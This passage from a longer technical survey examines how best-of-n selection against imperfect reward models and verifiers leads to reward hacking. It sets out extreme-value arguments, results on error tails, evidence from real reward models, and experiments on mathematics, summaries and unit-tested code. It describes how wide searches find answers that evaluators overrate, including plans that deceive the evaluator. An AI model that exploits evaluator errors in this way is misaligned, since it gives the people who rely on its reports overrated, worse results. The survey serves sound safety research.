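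Their main tool is extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many draws. They compare the typical highest score in each population and examine how the gap changes as n grows, relative to the random variation in those highest scores. If this relative gap grows without limit, the leading population's share of the wins approaches 100%. If it approaches a fixed value, so does each population's share, as happens with exponential scores and a fixed bonus.

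By the approximation in the last section, the highest of m draws from a normal population with average μ and standard deviation σ is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln m). Since √(2 ln m) keeps growing with m while μ stays fixed, the population with the larger standard deviation produces the highest scores once m is large enough. The averages then matter only if the standard deviations are equal.

Going from one candidate to two improves accuracy if a random correct answer is more likely than not to outscore a random incorrect one. For normally distributed scores, this depends only on whether correct answers have the higher average score. Accuracy can rise or fall at this first step and rise or fall in the long run, which gives four phases.

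| | Correct answers have the wider spread | Incorrect answers have the wider spread |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answers score higher on average** | Accuracy rises towards 100% | Accuracy rises, then falls towards zero |
| **Incorrect answers score higher on average** | Accuracy falls, then rises towards 100% | Accuracy falls towards zero |

Yano and colleagues identify the top right-hand phase with reward hacking. An evaluator in this phase passes any test that compares answers two at a time, because it usually scores the correct one higher. The problem appears only when the search covers many candidates. This case is not unusual, since in the scores Yano and colleagues collected from real reward models, correct answers had the higher average and incorrect answers often had the wider spread.

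They estimate where the turn comes by setting the two typical highest scores equal. With subscripts c for correct and w for wrong,

μc + σc√(2 ln n) = μw + σw√(2 ln n),

and solving for n gives the crossover

n* = exp( (μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²) ).

Suppose correct answers have a standard deviation of 1 and wrong ones 1.5. If correct answers score one point higher on average, n* = exp(1/0.5) = e², or about 7. If they score two points higher, n* = exp(4/0.5) = e⁸, or about 3,000. Doubling the difference in averages raises the crossover to its fourth power, and so does halving the difference in spreads. A modest improvement in an evaluator can therefore raise the crossover from a common search size to one that few people would use, and a slightly larger difference in spread can lower it again.

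The researchers who proposed the formula acknowledge that it is rough. It gives the scale of n at which the wrong answers catch up, not the exact n at which accuracy peaks. It also leaves out how common each population is. Their fuller equation accounts for this by using the number of candidates of each kind instead of the total, but they found that the correction made little difference to their results.

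For rare kinds it makes a large difference. If the widely spread population in the first case is only 1% of candidates, the fuller equation puts the crossover at about 330,000 candidates instead of 7. Even that is too low, because √(2 ln n) overstates the highest of n draws. A direct calculation from the normal distribution shows that the two kinds become equally common only among plans that score above 5.95, which about one candidate in 1.4 million does. For a rare flaw, the short formula would therefore predict a takeover at far too few candidates. With normal scores, making a kind rarer still delays its takeover but can't prevent it, because a population's share enters the equation only inside a logarithm.

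### Why spread outweighs value at extreme scores

The theory of competing populations predicts which kind of plan wins, but not how good the winner is. Gui and colleagues address this with a result they call "Scale beats shift". They let the spread of the error depend on a plan's true value, so the evaluator may be more accurate about good plans than bad ones, or the reverse. They assume that the errors are normally distributed with mean zero at every true value, and that the true values are bounded. If the spread is largest at exactly one true value, the winner's average true value approaches that value as the number of candidates, n, grows.

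So the search ends up selecting the plans that the evaluator scores least accurately, rather than the best plans. This does no harm if those plans are also the best, but if they are bad, a wide enough search returns plans worse than one picked at random, even though every score is unbiased.

For example, one plan might have a true value of 2 and an error with a standard deviation of 1, while another has a true value of 0 and an error with a standard deviation of 1.5.

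- To score 3, the good plan needs an error of one standard deviation, and the poor plan needs two. A score of 3 is good evidence for the good plan.
- To score 6, each plan needs an error of four of its own standard deviations.
- To score 10, the good plan needs eight standard deviations, and the poor plan only 6.7. The poor plan is now about 12,000 times likelier to produce such a score.

If scoring errors are normally distributed, a plan with true value r and error spread σ receives a score s with likelihood proportional to (1/σ)exp(−(s − r)²/(2σ²)). Expanding the square gives an s² term whose coefficient depends only on σ, and an s term whose coefficient also depends on r. When s is large enough, the s² term dominates, so any difference in spread, however small, outweighs any difference in value.

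The spread of errors can vary in this way even with an ordinary evaluator. Gui and colleagues give the example of errors proportional to the true value, as when a forecast is typically off by some percentage. The plans with true values furthest from zero, in either direction, then have the largest errors. If the worst possible plan is further from zero than the best, searches over very many candidates return plans close to the worst.

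The result describes the limit of very high scores, and a planner with a few hundred candidates may never reach scores at which the squared term dominates. The result also requires normal errors of unequal spread, and the unequal spread causes the problem. If every plan has the same normal error, the expected true value rises with the score, as Gao and colleagues showed.

### Adjusting each kind by its own error

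The last section's remedy for an overrated winner was to shrink every score towards the average by the same fraction, which corrects the forecast but leaves the ranking alone. With several kinds of plan, the right fraction differs from kind to kind, and the ranking changes. For a plan of kind k, the expected true value is

μₖ + λₖ(score − bₖ − μₖ),

where μₖ is the average true value of that kind, bₖ is its average bonus, and λₖ is the reliability of the scores within it.

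This adjustment also applies to the mixture in which 1% of plans have a doubled spread. If the true values in both kinds have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, and the evaluator scores ordinary plans perfectly, then ordinary plans have a reliability of 1, and a score of 3 means a value of 3. Rare plans have a score variance of 4, of which only 1 comes from differences in true value, so their reliability is 1/4. A rare plan that scores 4 has an expected value of 1, and a rare plan would have to score more than 12 to be a better choice than an ordinary plan that scores 3. After the adjustment, the rare kind's estimates have a standard deviation of only one half, so rare plans almost never win a search of 10,000, where previously they won 91% of the time. For the routes without a rest break, the adjustment is to take off the five minutes.

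This adjustment fully corrects for the second and third mechanisms, provided that the evaluator can tell which kind each plan belongs to. Often it can't, and this may be the whole problem. A checking program that could pick out the routes with no break would already have rejected them. Applying a single fraction to every plan's score gives no protection. In the mixture, the variance of all the scores is 1.03, so the overall reliability is 0.97, and the rare plan's score of 4 shrinks only to 3.9. The adjustment works best for kinds of plan that someone has already identified and measured, which are the least likely to cause surprises.

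In an intermediate case, the designers know that a poorly evaluated kind of plan exists, how common it is, and how widely its scores spread, but can't recognise its members. A plan's score is then evidence of which kind it belongs to. The values in the table follow from Bayes' rule and the same assumptions as before.

| Score | Probability that the plan is of the rare kind | Expected true value |
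|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 13% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 67% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 98% | 1.3 |
| 6 | Over 99.9% | 1.5 |

The probability at a score of 4 is lower than the 88% given earlier because that figure covered all scores above 4. The expected value is highest at a score of about 3.2, so a planner choosing between a plan scoring 3.2 and one scoring 5 should take the first. The expected value rises again only once the plan is almost certainly of the rare kind, and then by only a quarter of a point for each extra point of score. To use such a curve, the designers need a fair estimate of how common the rare kind is. If they think it is much rarer than it really is, they will trust scores that they should not.

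### When top performers are not the most able

Social scientists have studied the same reversal in people and firms. In *A normative theory of luck*, Liu and Tsay (2023) describe a model from Denrell and Liu's 2012 paper, *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*. People in the model vary in ability, but they vary more in how strongly an early success makes later successes more likely. As a result, the very highest results go mostly to people who have a lucky start and for whom this effect is strong, while the group just below the top has the highest average ability.

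Liu and Tsay cite evidence from 8,297 acts in the American pop charts between 1980 and 2008. An act that reached the top 20 could expect its next single to peak between 40th and 45th place. Acts that peaked between 22nd and 30th had the best predicted rank for their next single. The model predicts this pattern, but the pattern doesn't establish that reinforced luck was the cause. A novelty record, for example, might sell extremely well once for reasons unrelated to success leading to more success.

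In the later work, Denrell and colleagues show that more selection can lower average skill even without reinforcement or unequal spread. They simulate an industry of 50 firms, half of them skilled on average. In each period, new firms replace the worst-performing 10%. Each firm's luck is fixed when it enters. When luck is normally distributed, the share of skilled firms rises over time. When luck has a long tail, the share rises at first and then falls back almost to one half, so firms that have survived for 100 periods are less likely to be skilled than firms that have survived for 20. A firm needs extreme luck to survive that long, and unskilled firms are nearly as likely to have it as skilled ones.

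In this model, selection can undo its own gains but does not end up worse than a random choice. With long-tailed luck, the share of skilled firms above the threshold provably returns to its starting value, because skilled and unskilled firms draw their luck from the same distribution. Gui and colleagues prove that selection can do worse than a random choice when the worse plans have wider errors than the better ones.

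When the simulated firms drew fresh, independent luck each period instead of keeping the same luck, the share of skilled firms kept rising even with a long tail, because survivors had passed many separate tests. Similarly, a planner gains nothing by running the same evaluator over the shortlist again if it repeats its errors on each plan. A second evaluator helps only as far as its errors are independent of the first one's.

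### The same mathematics favours unusual plans that are better

The rare kind of plan need not be bad for these calculations to hold. The top ranks fill up with whichever kind has the highest extreme scores, and a kind can have such scores because some of its plans really are exceptional. In March's model the spread is in actual performance, so the high-variance organisation that finishes first has done best. He asks whether anyone can do exceptionally well, and not just better than average, without departing from conventional practice. He answers that it depends on the kind of knowledge involved and how that knowledge affects the upper tail of performance.

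Standard methods tend to make results better and more uniform. This reduces the chance of finishing last but can also reduce the chance of finishing first. March therefore suggests that several independent projects may beat one well-coordinated effort when only the best result counts, even if their average result is lower.

In one of the four phases that Yano and colleagues describe, incorrect answers score higher on average than correct ones, but the correct answers' scores vary more. A search of a few candidates then does worse than a single try, while a search of very many does far better. The formula for the crossover is the same, with the two populations swapped. Anyone who tested such an evaluator only in narrow searches would conclude that searching makes results worse.

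In the mixture with the doubled spread, a rare plan that scores 4 has an expected value of 1 if the rare kind's extra spread is pure error. If the extra spread is real, because some unusual plans are much better than ordinary ones and others much worse, the same plan is worth 4, and the planner should carry it out. The scores have the same distribution in both cases, so no analysis of the scores alone can tell the cases apart. That requires measuring the true value of a sample of rare plans, and finding 30 of them at random takes about 3,000 draws.

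## Theory: when a wider search still improves the chosen plan and when it harms it

A plan can be overrated and unusual and still be better than anything a narrower search would have found. Adding more candidates can lower the true value of the chosen plan, depending on how common very large scoring errors are and whether the errors are larger for some plans than for others.

In the simplest model, a score is the plan's true value plus an independent error, so knowing how good a plan is doesn't help predict how far off its score will be. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) proved that the outcome then depends on the tail of the error distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), which is mainly about training, repeats the result. The theorems describe a candidate picked at random from those that score above a threshold, and raising the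 threshold has much the same effect as widening the search.

### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

If the errors are light-tailed, stronger selection keeps raising the true value. Light-tailed here means that the chance of an error above t + 1, divided by the chance of an error above t, approaches zero as t grows. Normal errors meet this condition. Only 0.9% of those above four standard deviations are also above five, and the share keeps shrinking further out. With light-tailed errors, if true values have a finite average and no upper limit, the expected true value of a candidate scoring above t grows without limit as t rises.

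The proof compares plans worth less than some level, say 10, with plans worth more than 11. To score above t, a plan in the lower group needs an error of more than t − 10, while an error of t − 11 is enough for any plan in the higher group. The higher group may be extremely rare, but the advantage of needing one point less error grows without limit as t rises, so it eventually outweighs any rarity. The same argument works for any other level.

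If the errors have a sufficiently heavy tail, the expected true value of the chosen plan returns to the average of all candidates. This theorem requires the errors to be subexponential, which means roughly that when two of them have an enormous sum, one almost always accounts for nearly all of it. It also requires the tail of the true values to be lighter than the tail of the errors, by a factor that grows faster than tᵖ for some p above 1.

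The two theorems differ because the most likely way to get a very high score depends on the distributions of value and error. Suppose a plan scores 20, and value and error have the same distribution. If both are normal with a standard deviation of one, a value of 10 plus an error of 10 is about e¹⁰⁰ times likelier than a value of 0 plus an error of 20. Under a normal distribution, each further point is harder to get than the last, so high scores combine some of each. If both densities are instead proportional to 1/(1 + |x|)⁴, the combination of 0 and 20 is about 1,100 times likelier than 10 and 10. A very high score then usually comes from one extreme component and one ordinary one. If the errors have the heavier tail, the extreme component is nearly always the error, and the plan's true value is ordinary.

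With independent errors, the winner is on average at least as good as a random candidate. Suppose we fix one candidate's error and all its rivals' scores. The candidate then wins only if its true value exceeds some level, and plans above a given level are on average at least as good as plans in general. This holds for any error and any rivals' scores, so it also holds on average across them. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* gives the version of this argument for thresholds.

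"Catastrophic" therefore seems a strong word for a result in which selection is no worse than choosing at random. How bad the result is depends on the generator. An average delivery route is usable, but an average attempt at a difficult proof is worthless, and a planner that returned one would have lost everything that selection was meant to add. The return to the average also means that widening the search can do harm, as when the top-scoring plan from 20 candidates is better than a random choice but the top-scoring plan from a million is not.

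### Three outcomes when values have a limit

The light-tail theorem assumes that there is always a better plan to find. In many tasks there isn't, because no answer can be better than a correct one. Gui and colleagues assume that true values lie in a fixed range and that the errors are independent of those values. Under these assumptions, they find three possible outcomes.

- With normal errors, the winner's true value never falls as n grows, and it approaches the best possible value.
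- With Laplace errors, which have an exponential tail on each side, it never falls but levels off below the best possible value.
- With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually returns to the average of all candidates.

The hazard function from the last section determines which of these happens. Here, one point of true value replaces the one-point bonus. As scores rise, a good plan's advantage keeps growing if the errors are normal, levels off at a constant if they are Laplace, and disappears if they are heavy-tailed. The next table applies this to a generator whose candidates are worth 0 or 1 with equal probability. All three error distributions have a scale of one.

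| Score | Chance the plan is good: normal errors | Laplace errors | Cauchy errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 67% |
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 71% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 60% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 55% |
| 100 | Practically 100% | 73% | 50.5% |

With Cauchy errors, about one candidate in 310 scores above 100, so searching a few hundred candidates makes the winner's score almost uninformative. A planner that could choose any candidate would do better to take one scoring about 2 than the one with the highest score.

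The three outcomes are limits that a planner may never get near. With normal errors and values spread evenly over the range, the shortfall from the best possible value eventually shrinks like 1/√(2 ln n) for n candidates, so halving it takes n⁴ candidates. A return to the average can be just as slow. Gui and colleagues simulated searches of up to 512 candidates with errors from Student's t-distribution, whose tail gets lighter as its degrees-of-freedom parameter rises. With six degrees of freedom or fewer, the true value peaked and then fell at all six levels of correlation they tried. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512 candidates, although in theory it must eventually fall.

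A wider search can also lead to worse plans when score and value are highly correlated. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* considers values spread evenly over a range and errors that follow a power law, which has a very heavy tail. It suggests that in this case, even with a correlation of 0.99, choosing from less than about the top 14% of scores can be counterproductive. Picking the best of roughly seven candidates is about that selective. Choosing safely from the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

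### Where the curve can turn down

Gui and colleagues also have results that don't assume independent errors. They use the function Q(u) introduced earlier, the average true value of candidates whose scores exceed a fraction u of the generator's output. If V(n) is the average true value of the winner of n, then adding one more candidate changes it by

V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u).

The formula is a weighted sum of the rises and falls in Q. A new candidate matters only if it outranks the current winner and replaces it. The weight uⁿ(1 − u) is the probability that this replacement moves the winner's rank from below u to above it, which requires all n earlier candidates to be below u and the new one above. The weight is largest at u = n/(n + 1), so the effect of adding an eleventh candidate depends mostly on whether Q is rising or falling around the cutoff for the top tenth of scores.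 For the 1,001st candidate, the relevant cutoff is the top thousandth.

A wider search can therefore lower the winner's average true value only if Q falls somewhere, meaning that in some part of the ranking, higher-scoring candidates are worse on average than lower-scoring ones. Gui and colleagues also prove that the curve of the winner's average true value against n has no more turning points than Q has. If Q rises and then falls, this average either rises to a single peak and then falls, or falls from the start. The best n is then the first at which adding another candidate brings no improvement. If Q has several peaks, that rule can stop the search too soon.

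In the delivery example, Q rises over almost the whole ranking and then drops sharply in the top 1/2,000, which contains the routes over Quarry Lane. The curve therefore has one peak, at about 85 routes, where the chosen route saves 6.7 minutes on average. Beyond about 820 routes, the average saving is negative.

The location of a fault in the ranking also determines when it becomes noticeable. Compare two evaluators that differ only in the top fraction δ of scores. The average true values of their winners differ by at most

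(best possible value − worst possible value) × (1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ),

which is at most nδ times the range of values. The fault can therefore have little effect until n is around 1/δ. For Quarry Lane, δ is 1/2,000, and a search of 100 routes has a 4.9% chance of being affected. That lowers the average saving by 1.3 minutes, which a dispatcher could easily put down to traffic.

A test on 1,000 candidates with known true values can't rule out a decline in a wider search, even if the winner's value is still rising at n = 1,000. Gui and colleagues show that a rare heavy-tailed component in the errors could leave the observed curve almost unchanged and still eventually return the winner's value to the average. They advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of candidates actually checked.

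### What a small average error guarantees

An engineer usually knows much less about an evaluator than its whole curve Q. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assume only that the evaluator's mean squared error over the generator's ordinary output is ε². They then ask how far the average true value of best-of-n's answers can fall below that of a better method, called the comparator. This shortfall is the regret.

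Whether a wider search helps or harms depends on coverage, which measures how often the generator produces the kind of answer the comparator would give. The coverage coefficient C is the average, over the comparator's answers, of how many times more likely the comparator is than the generator to give that answer. If the comparator picks at random from the best 1% of the generator's output, C is 100. A larger C means good answers are harder to find.

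For true values between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, Huang and colleagues prove that the regret is at most about

C/n + ε√n.

The C/n term falls because a wider search is more likely to include a good answer. The ε√n term rises because best-of-n can make any answer up to n times more common than it is in the generator's output. If all the badly scored answers become n times more common, the mean squared error among winners is nε², so a typical error is ε√n.

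The bound is lowest when n is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), where it is proportional to (Cε²)^(1/3). Even with this choice of n, making the typical error ten times smaller reduces the guaranteed regret by a factor of only 4.6. The lowest regret that any method can guarantee is proportional to ε√C, so it would fall by the full factor of ten. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can't achieve this optimum in general, but a more pessimistic rule for choosing among the candidates can. Best-of-n comes close when the comparator is at most a moderate number of times as likely as the generator to give any particular answer. This condition holds when the comparator picks at random from the best 1% of answers, because it is then 100 times as likely as the generator to give each of them.

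The rising term describes a worst case. For a given n, an evaluator comes close to it by concentrating all its error on one candidate in n. The error on that candidate can be as large as ε√n, and a search of n candidates includes at least one like it 63% of the time. The worst evaluator for a search of 100 candidates therefore differs from the worst one for a search of 10,000. The theorem shows that a small average error is not enough to rule out harm, but it does not imply that any particular evaluator gets steadily worse as n grows. An evaluator with independent normal errors never does.

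In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) analyse the regret of a softer method that favours high-scoring plans without always choosing the highest-scoring one. They find that this smoothing reduces the harm from overoptimization, especially when the reward model is poor.

### Judging the winner by how often it is better

Block later reached a more favourable conclusion about best-of-n in work with Sriraman. They judge the method by its win rate, the probability that the chosen answer is better than a fresh random answer from the generator, counting a tie as half a win. They argue that this measure suits tasks such as conversation or creative writing, where people can say which of two answers they prefer but can't measure an answer's value on a scale.

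They also measure the evaluator's quality differently, by the share of random pairs of answers that it puts in the wrong order. Multiplying every score by ten greatly changes the mean squared error, but not this share or the answer that best-of-n returns. If the share is q, the regret in win rate is at most about n × q, again ignoring logarithms, plus a coverage term that shrinks as n grows. No other method that uses the same samples and scores can guarantee much lower regret than best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

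The two papers do not contradict each other, because they count losses differently. The bad cases for best-of-n in the earlier paper depend on rare answers whose scores are very wrong. Such an answer can greatly lower the average true value, but it counts as only one loss in a win rate. The delivery planner shows this difference. With 1,000 routes, the chosen route takes 1.6 minutes longer on average than the usual one. This makes it worse on average than a random route from the generator, although it beats a random route about 60% of the time. In 61% of searches, no route uses Quarry Lane, and the chosen route is nearly always better than a random one. In the other 39%, the driver reaches the barrier and loses 20 minutes, but this lowers the win rate no more than losing by a second would.

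A win rate is a reasonable standard for a chatbot whose worst answer is merely dull, but it doesn't measure how bad the losing choices are, which matters most for a planner whose occasional bad choice does serious harm. Even when results are judged by win rate, reward hacking eventually appears as the search widens, because the n × q term keeps growing. If the evaluator puts one pair in 1,000 in the wrong order, the theorem guarantees nothing for searches of more than about 1,000 answers.

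### Errors that depend on the plan

The most serious objection to the tail theorems is that real errors are unlikely to be independent of value. A complicated plan may have larger effects, good or bad, and be harder to evaluate. If a plan is bad because it deceives the evaluator, the deception both raises its score and lowers its true value. Kwa and colleagues say that independence doesn't seem to hold in practice, and that reasonable-looking substitute assumptions often fail.

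One such substitute would be to assume that errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which true values follow a standard normal distribution. Plans worth between −1 and 1, about two thirds of the total, have normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation 2. The evaluator scores all other plans without error.

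The next table compares this evaluator with one whose errors follow the same normal distribution for every plan. The second evaluator is less accurate because it also misjudges the best and worst plans.

| Score | Expected true value: same errors for every plan | Expected true value: errors only between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
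| 10 | 2.0 | 0.56 |

The more accurate evaluator is a much better guide at a score of 2 but a much worse one at a score of 4, which about one in 55 of its candidates exceeds. A plan worth 4 is about as rare as a four-standard-deviation event, while a mediocre plan can score 4 with an error of one and a half or two standard deviations. The more accurate evaluator makes no errors on excellent plans, so it also lacks the overestimates that would have lifted some of them above the mediocre ones.

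Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the last column as zero, but it is 1. Among the plans with errors, those errors are light-tailed and don't depend on value, so the best plans in that group still tend to get the very high scores. Their main point still holds, because the expected value would grow without limit if the same errors affected every plan. If the errors instead affect only plans worth between −2 and −1, the highest scores belong to plans worth about −1, which is worse than choosing at random. This is the mechanism behind "Scale beats shift" in the last section.

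A wider search can make the chosen plan worse even when the errors have the same spread for every kind of plan. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* constructs a case in which the errors have an average of zero and the same variance at every true value, yet stronger selection drives the expected value of the chosen plan down without limit. The best plans are worth zero, and there is no limit to how bad a plan can be. The density of the errors falls off as a power of their size, with an exponent that is 5 for the best plans and approaches 4 as plans get worse. Worse plans therefore have only a slightly heavier tail of errors, but at extreme scores that difference determines which plans are chosen. Comparing the evaluator's average error and variance on good and bad plans would not reveal the problem.

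Errors that depend on the plans' true values can also be harmless. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies values and errors that are jointly normal, which means they may be correlated but every weighted sum of them is normal. If the values have the larger variance, the expected value keeps rising with the score, whatever the correlation between value and error. But among the top scorers, the correlation between score and value falls to zero as the cutoff rises. Scores that hardly predict quality within a shortlist are therefore not evidence that the selection did harm.

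In the other case, the errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be largest for the worst plans, and the expected value falls to the lowest possible value. It falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail, because a huge error is then stronger evidence of a bad plan. The usual advice to look for light-tailed errors would therefore be misleading here, although it makes sense when errors are independent of a plan's value and heavier tails are the danger.

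How the errors depend on the true values therefore matters at least as much as how heavy the tail is. In best-of-n, squeezing all the scores into the range from 0 to 1 without changing their order removes any heavy tail, but the same candidate still wins. On the new scale, however, the errors are no longer independent of the true values.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and a larger one called Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the generated texts were approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens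 were ambiguous, but consistent with a light tail.

Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also used optimization to build sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's output. Llama would produce that sequence with probability about e^(−1340), so no feasible search over Llama's samples would find it.

Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, and if those errors were also independent of value, stronger selection should keep improving true quality. Gao and colleagues nevertheless found that true quality rose and then fell. Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because error and value depend on each other, perhaps because people dislike the same features of a text that produce large errors. Alternatively, they suggest, a stronger search might find heavy tails in the open reward models, or the models that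 Gao and colleagues used might have had heavier-tailed errors.

The measurements can't settle this. A sample of 30,000 texts would probably contain no example of a fault that affects one text in a million, and the shape of the score distribution doesn't show whether the errors depend on the plan. The scores also have a light tail in the counterexample where all errors are between −1 and 1.

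## Controlled experiments: choosing among many language-model answers

Kwa and colleagues could not tell from the shape of a reward model's scores whether choosing the highest-scoring answer would help or harm. Researchers can test this more directly by varying only the number of candidates, and have done so since 2021 on mathematics problems, general requests and computer programs. In the early experiments, the true value of the chosen answer rose with the number of candidates and then fell. Researchers later tested many more evaluators and found that such a fall is uncommon in searches of up to a few hundred candidates.

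### How to test many search sizes at once

Experimenters can test different values of n without running a new search for each. They usually generate a large pool of answers to each question, then score every answer with the evaluator and grade it by the better standard. Simple counting then gives the average quality that best-of-n would achieve if it drew its candidates from the pool. Gao and colleagues took their version of this method from the paper on WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions using a web browser.

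Suppose the pool holds K answers, numbered from the lowest score to the highest. Answer number j wins if the program draws it and takes its other n − 1 candidates from the j − 1 answers below it. The probability of this is

C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(K, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. In a pool of 32, the top-scoring answer wins one search in eight when n is 4, and every search when n is 32. When n is close to the size of the pool, the result for each question therefore depends on one or two answers. Averaging over hundreds of questions makes up for this, but the curve for any single question is unreliable at that end.

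### The first experiments

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a six-billion-parameter language model, the verifier, to judge solutions to school mathematics problems. A generator wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and the verifier learned to predict which ones reached the right final answer. On new problems, they selected the solution the verifier rated most likely to be correct.

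Accuracy rose as the program chose among more solutions, up to 400, and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a wide search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly, and that this risk comes to outweigh the benefit of searching further. They used 100 solutions in most of their tests because that gave most of the improvement with modest computation. Using a verifier to choose among 100 solutions raised accuracy about as much as making the generator 30 times larger.

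This experiment has a clear standard of true value because a final answer is either right or wrong, although a solution can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. A small verifier worked well even with a much larger generator, and Cobbe and colleagues took this as a sign that the verifier often relied on rough cues instead of checking each step.

Gao and colleagues wanted far more measurements than they could afford to collect from human judges, so they replaced the judges with a reward model of six billion parameters, which they called the gold model. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labelled the one with the higher gold-model score as preferred. They used 90,000 of these labelled pairs to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers by a smaller model's score and treated the gold model's score as the true value.

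They found that the winner's average true value, measured from that of a single random answer, closely followed the formula

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence and α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. The winner's average score, by contrast, kept rising, and eventually did so roughly in a straight line with d. If the errors were normal and independent, true value would also rise in nearly a straight line, so the β term measures how far the results depart from that simple case.

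The curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The next table applies this to a reward model whose peak is at d = 2, a value chosen for illustration.

| Candidates | d | True gain, as a share of the greatest gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 83% |
| 150 | 2.0 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 2.9 | 81% |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 66% |

Under this formula, ten thousand candidates give about the same true value as ten, and the gain over a random answer would disappear only at about 24 million. So searching too widely wastes a great deal of computation long before it makes the answers worse than a random one. Gao and colleagues arrived at the formula from searches of up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results of a search of up to 60,000.

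Larger reward models and more training data led to higher true values. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The larger generator started with a higher true value and gained less from the search. However, its true value peaked at almost the same d, and its winners were overrated by almost the same amount. The researchers tried only two sizes of generator, but this is some evidence that a better generator does not in itself make a reward model easier to exploit.

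### A model in place of human judgement

The experiments by Gao and colleagues are good evidence that the winning answers are overrated. The researchers put the scores from both kinds of model on comparable scales, and the gap between the scores kept widening as the number of candidate answers grew. The experiments are weaker evidence that quality falls, because the "true" value is only another model's score.

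The gold model may itself misjudge unusual text, and a search of 60,000 candidates is likely to find some. If its score falls, people reading the same answers might not think they got worse. The smaller models were also trained to judge quality solely from the gold model's judgments. If it rewarded some empty mannerism, they would learn to reward it too, and the experiment would count the mannerism as real quality, making the method look safer than it is. Gao and colleagues also warn that results might not carry over to real settings because reward models tend to resemble one another. However, they saw similar-looking curves with WebGPT, so the pattern is not confined to one set of requests.

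The gold model's labels are also always consistent, whereas the human judges who label real training data often disagree. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with and without such disagreement. They used a public collection of answers from a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, and their gold model was a reward model that other researchers had trained on human preferences. They trained small reward models of 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, adding random errors to 25% of the labels in half of the training sets. Each reward model scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 requests.

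With some reward models, the true value rose and then fell as the search grew, as it had in the earlier work. With others it fell from the start, so picking an answer at random was best. In a few cases it fell or stayed flat over small and medium searches, then rose suddenly in large ones. The rise and fall appeared even with clean labels, but it was more pronounced with noisy labels and with less training data.

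Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a reward model with little training data has errors that vary sharply from one answer to the next, so a search over a few answers can produce a gain that disappears in a search over many. The reward models in this experiment were very small, and some learned from deliberately corrupted data. The results show which shapes are possible with a real language model, but not how often a carefully built reward model would produce each one.

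The researchers also deliberately built a fault into an evaluator. They generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and made the scores accurate except at the top, where better summaries received lower scores. The winner's true value eventually fell as the number of candidates increased. When the fault covered only the top 5% of summaries, a rule that relied less on the very highest scores did 10% better with about 50 or more candidates. We would expect the fault to matter at roughly that point, because the winner among 50 candidates comes from the top 5% in 92% of searches.

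### Programs that pass weak tests

Unit tests can measure the quality of computer programs without a second model. They run the code on sample inputs and compare the outputs with the correct ones. A short set of tests can serve as the evaluator, and a much longer set as the standard of true value. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) did this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using two collections of programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, to which other researchers had added many more tests.

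The search differs slightly from best-of-n because it stops at the first program that passes the short tests and returns it. If none passes within the permitted number of attempts, it returns nothing. Stroebl and colleagues generated at least 200 programs per task with each language model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, then ran the longer tests on every program that passed the short ones. A program that passes the short tests but fails the long ones is a false positive.

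For a single task, making more attempts raises the chance that some program passes but doesn't change the chance that a passing program is correct. If each attempt has probability a of being correct and passing, and probability b of being wrong and passing, then the first program to pass is wrong with probability b/(a + b), regardless of how many attempts came before it.

Over many tasks, however, trust does fall. A few attempts usually produce a correct program on easy tasks, so later attempts mostly go to hard tasks, where an attempt may be far more likely to produce a wrong program that passes than a correct one. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a = 50% and b = 1%, and half are hard, with a = 0.1% and b = 1%. The last column gives the average reward if a correct program earns one point, a wrong one loses one point, and returning nothing earns zero.

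| Attempts allowed | Correct program returned | Wrong program returned | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 1% | 0.24 |
| 6 | 49% | 4% | 0.45 |
| 200 | 53% | 41% | 0.12 |

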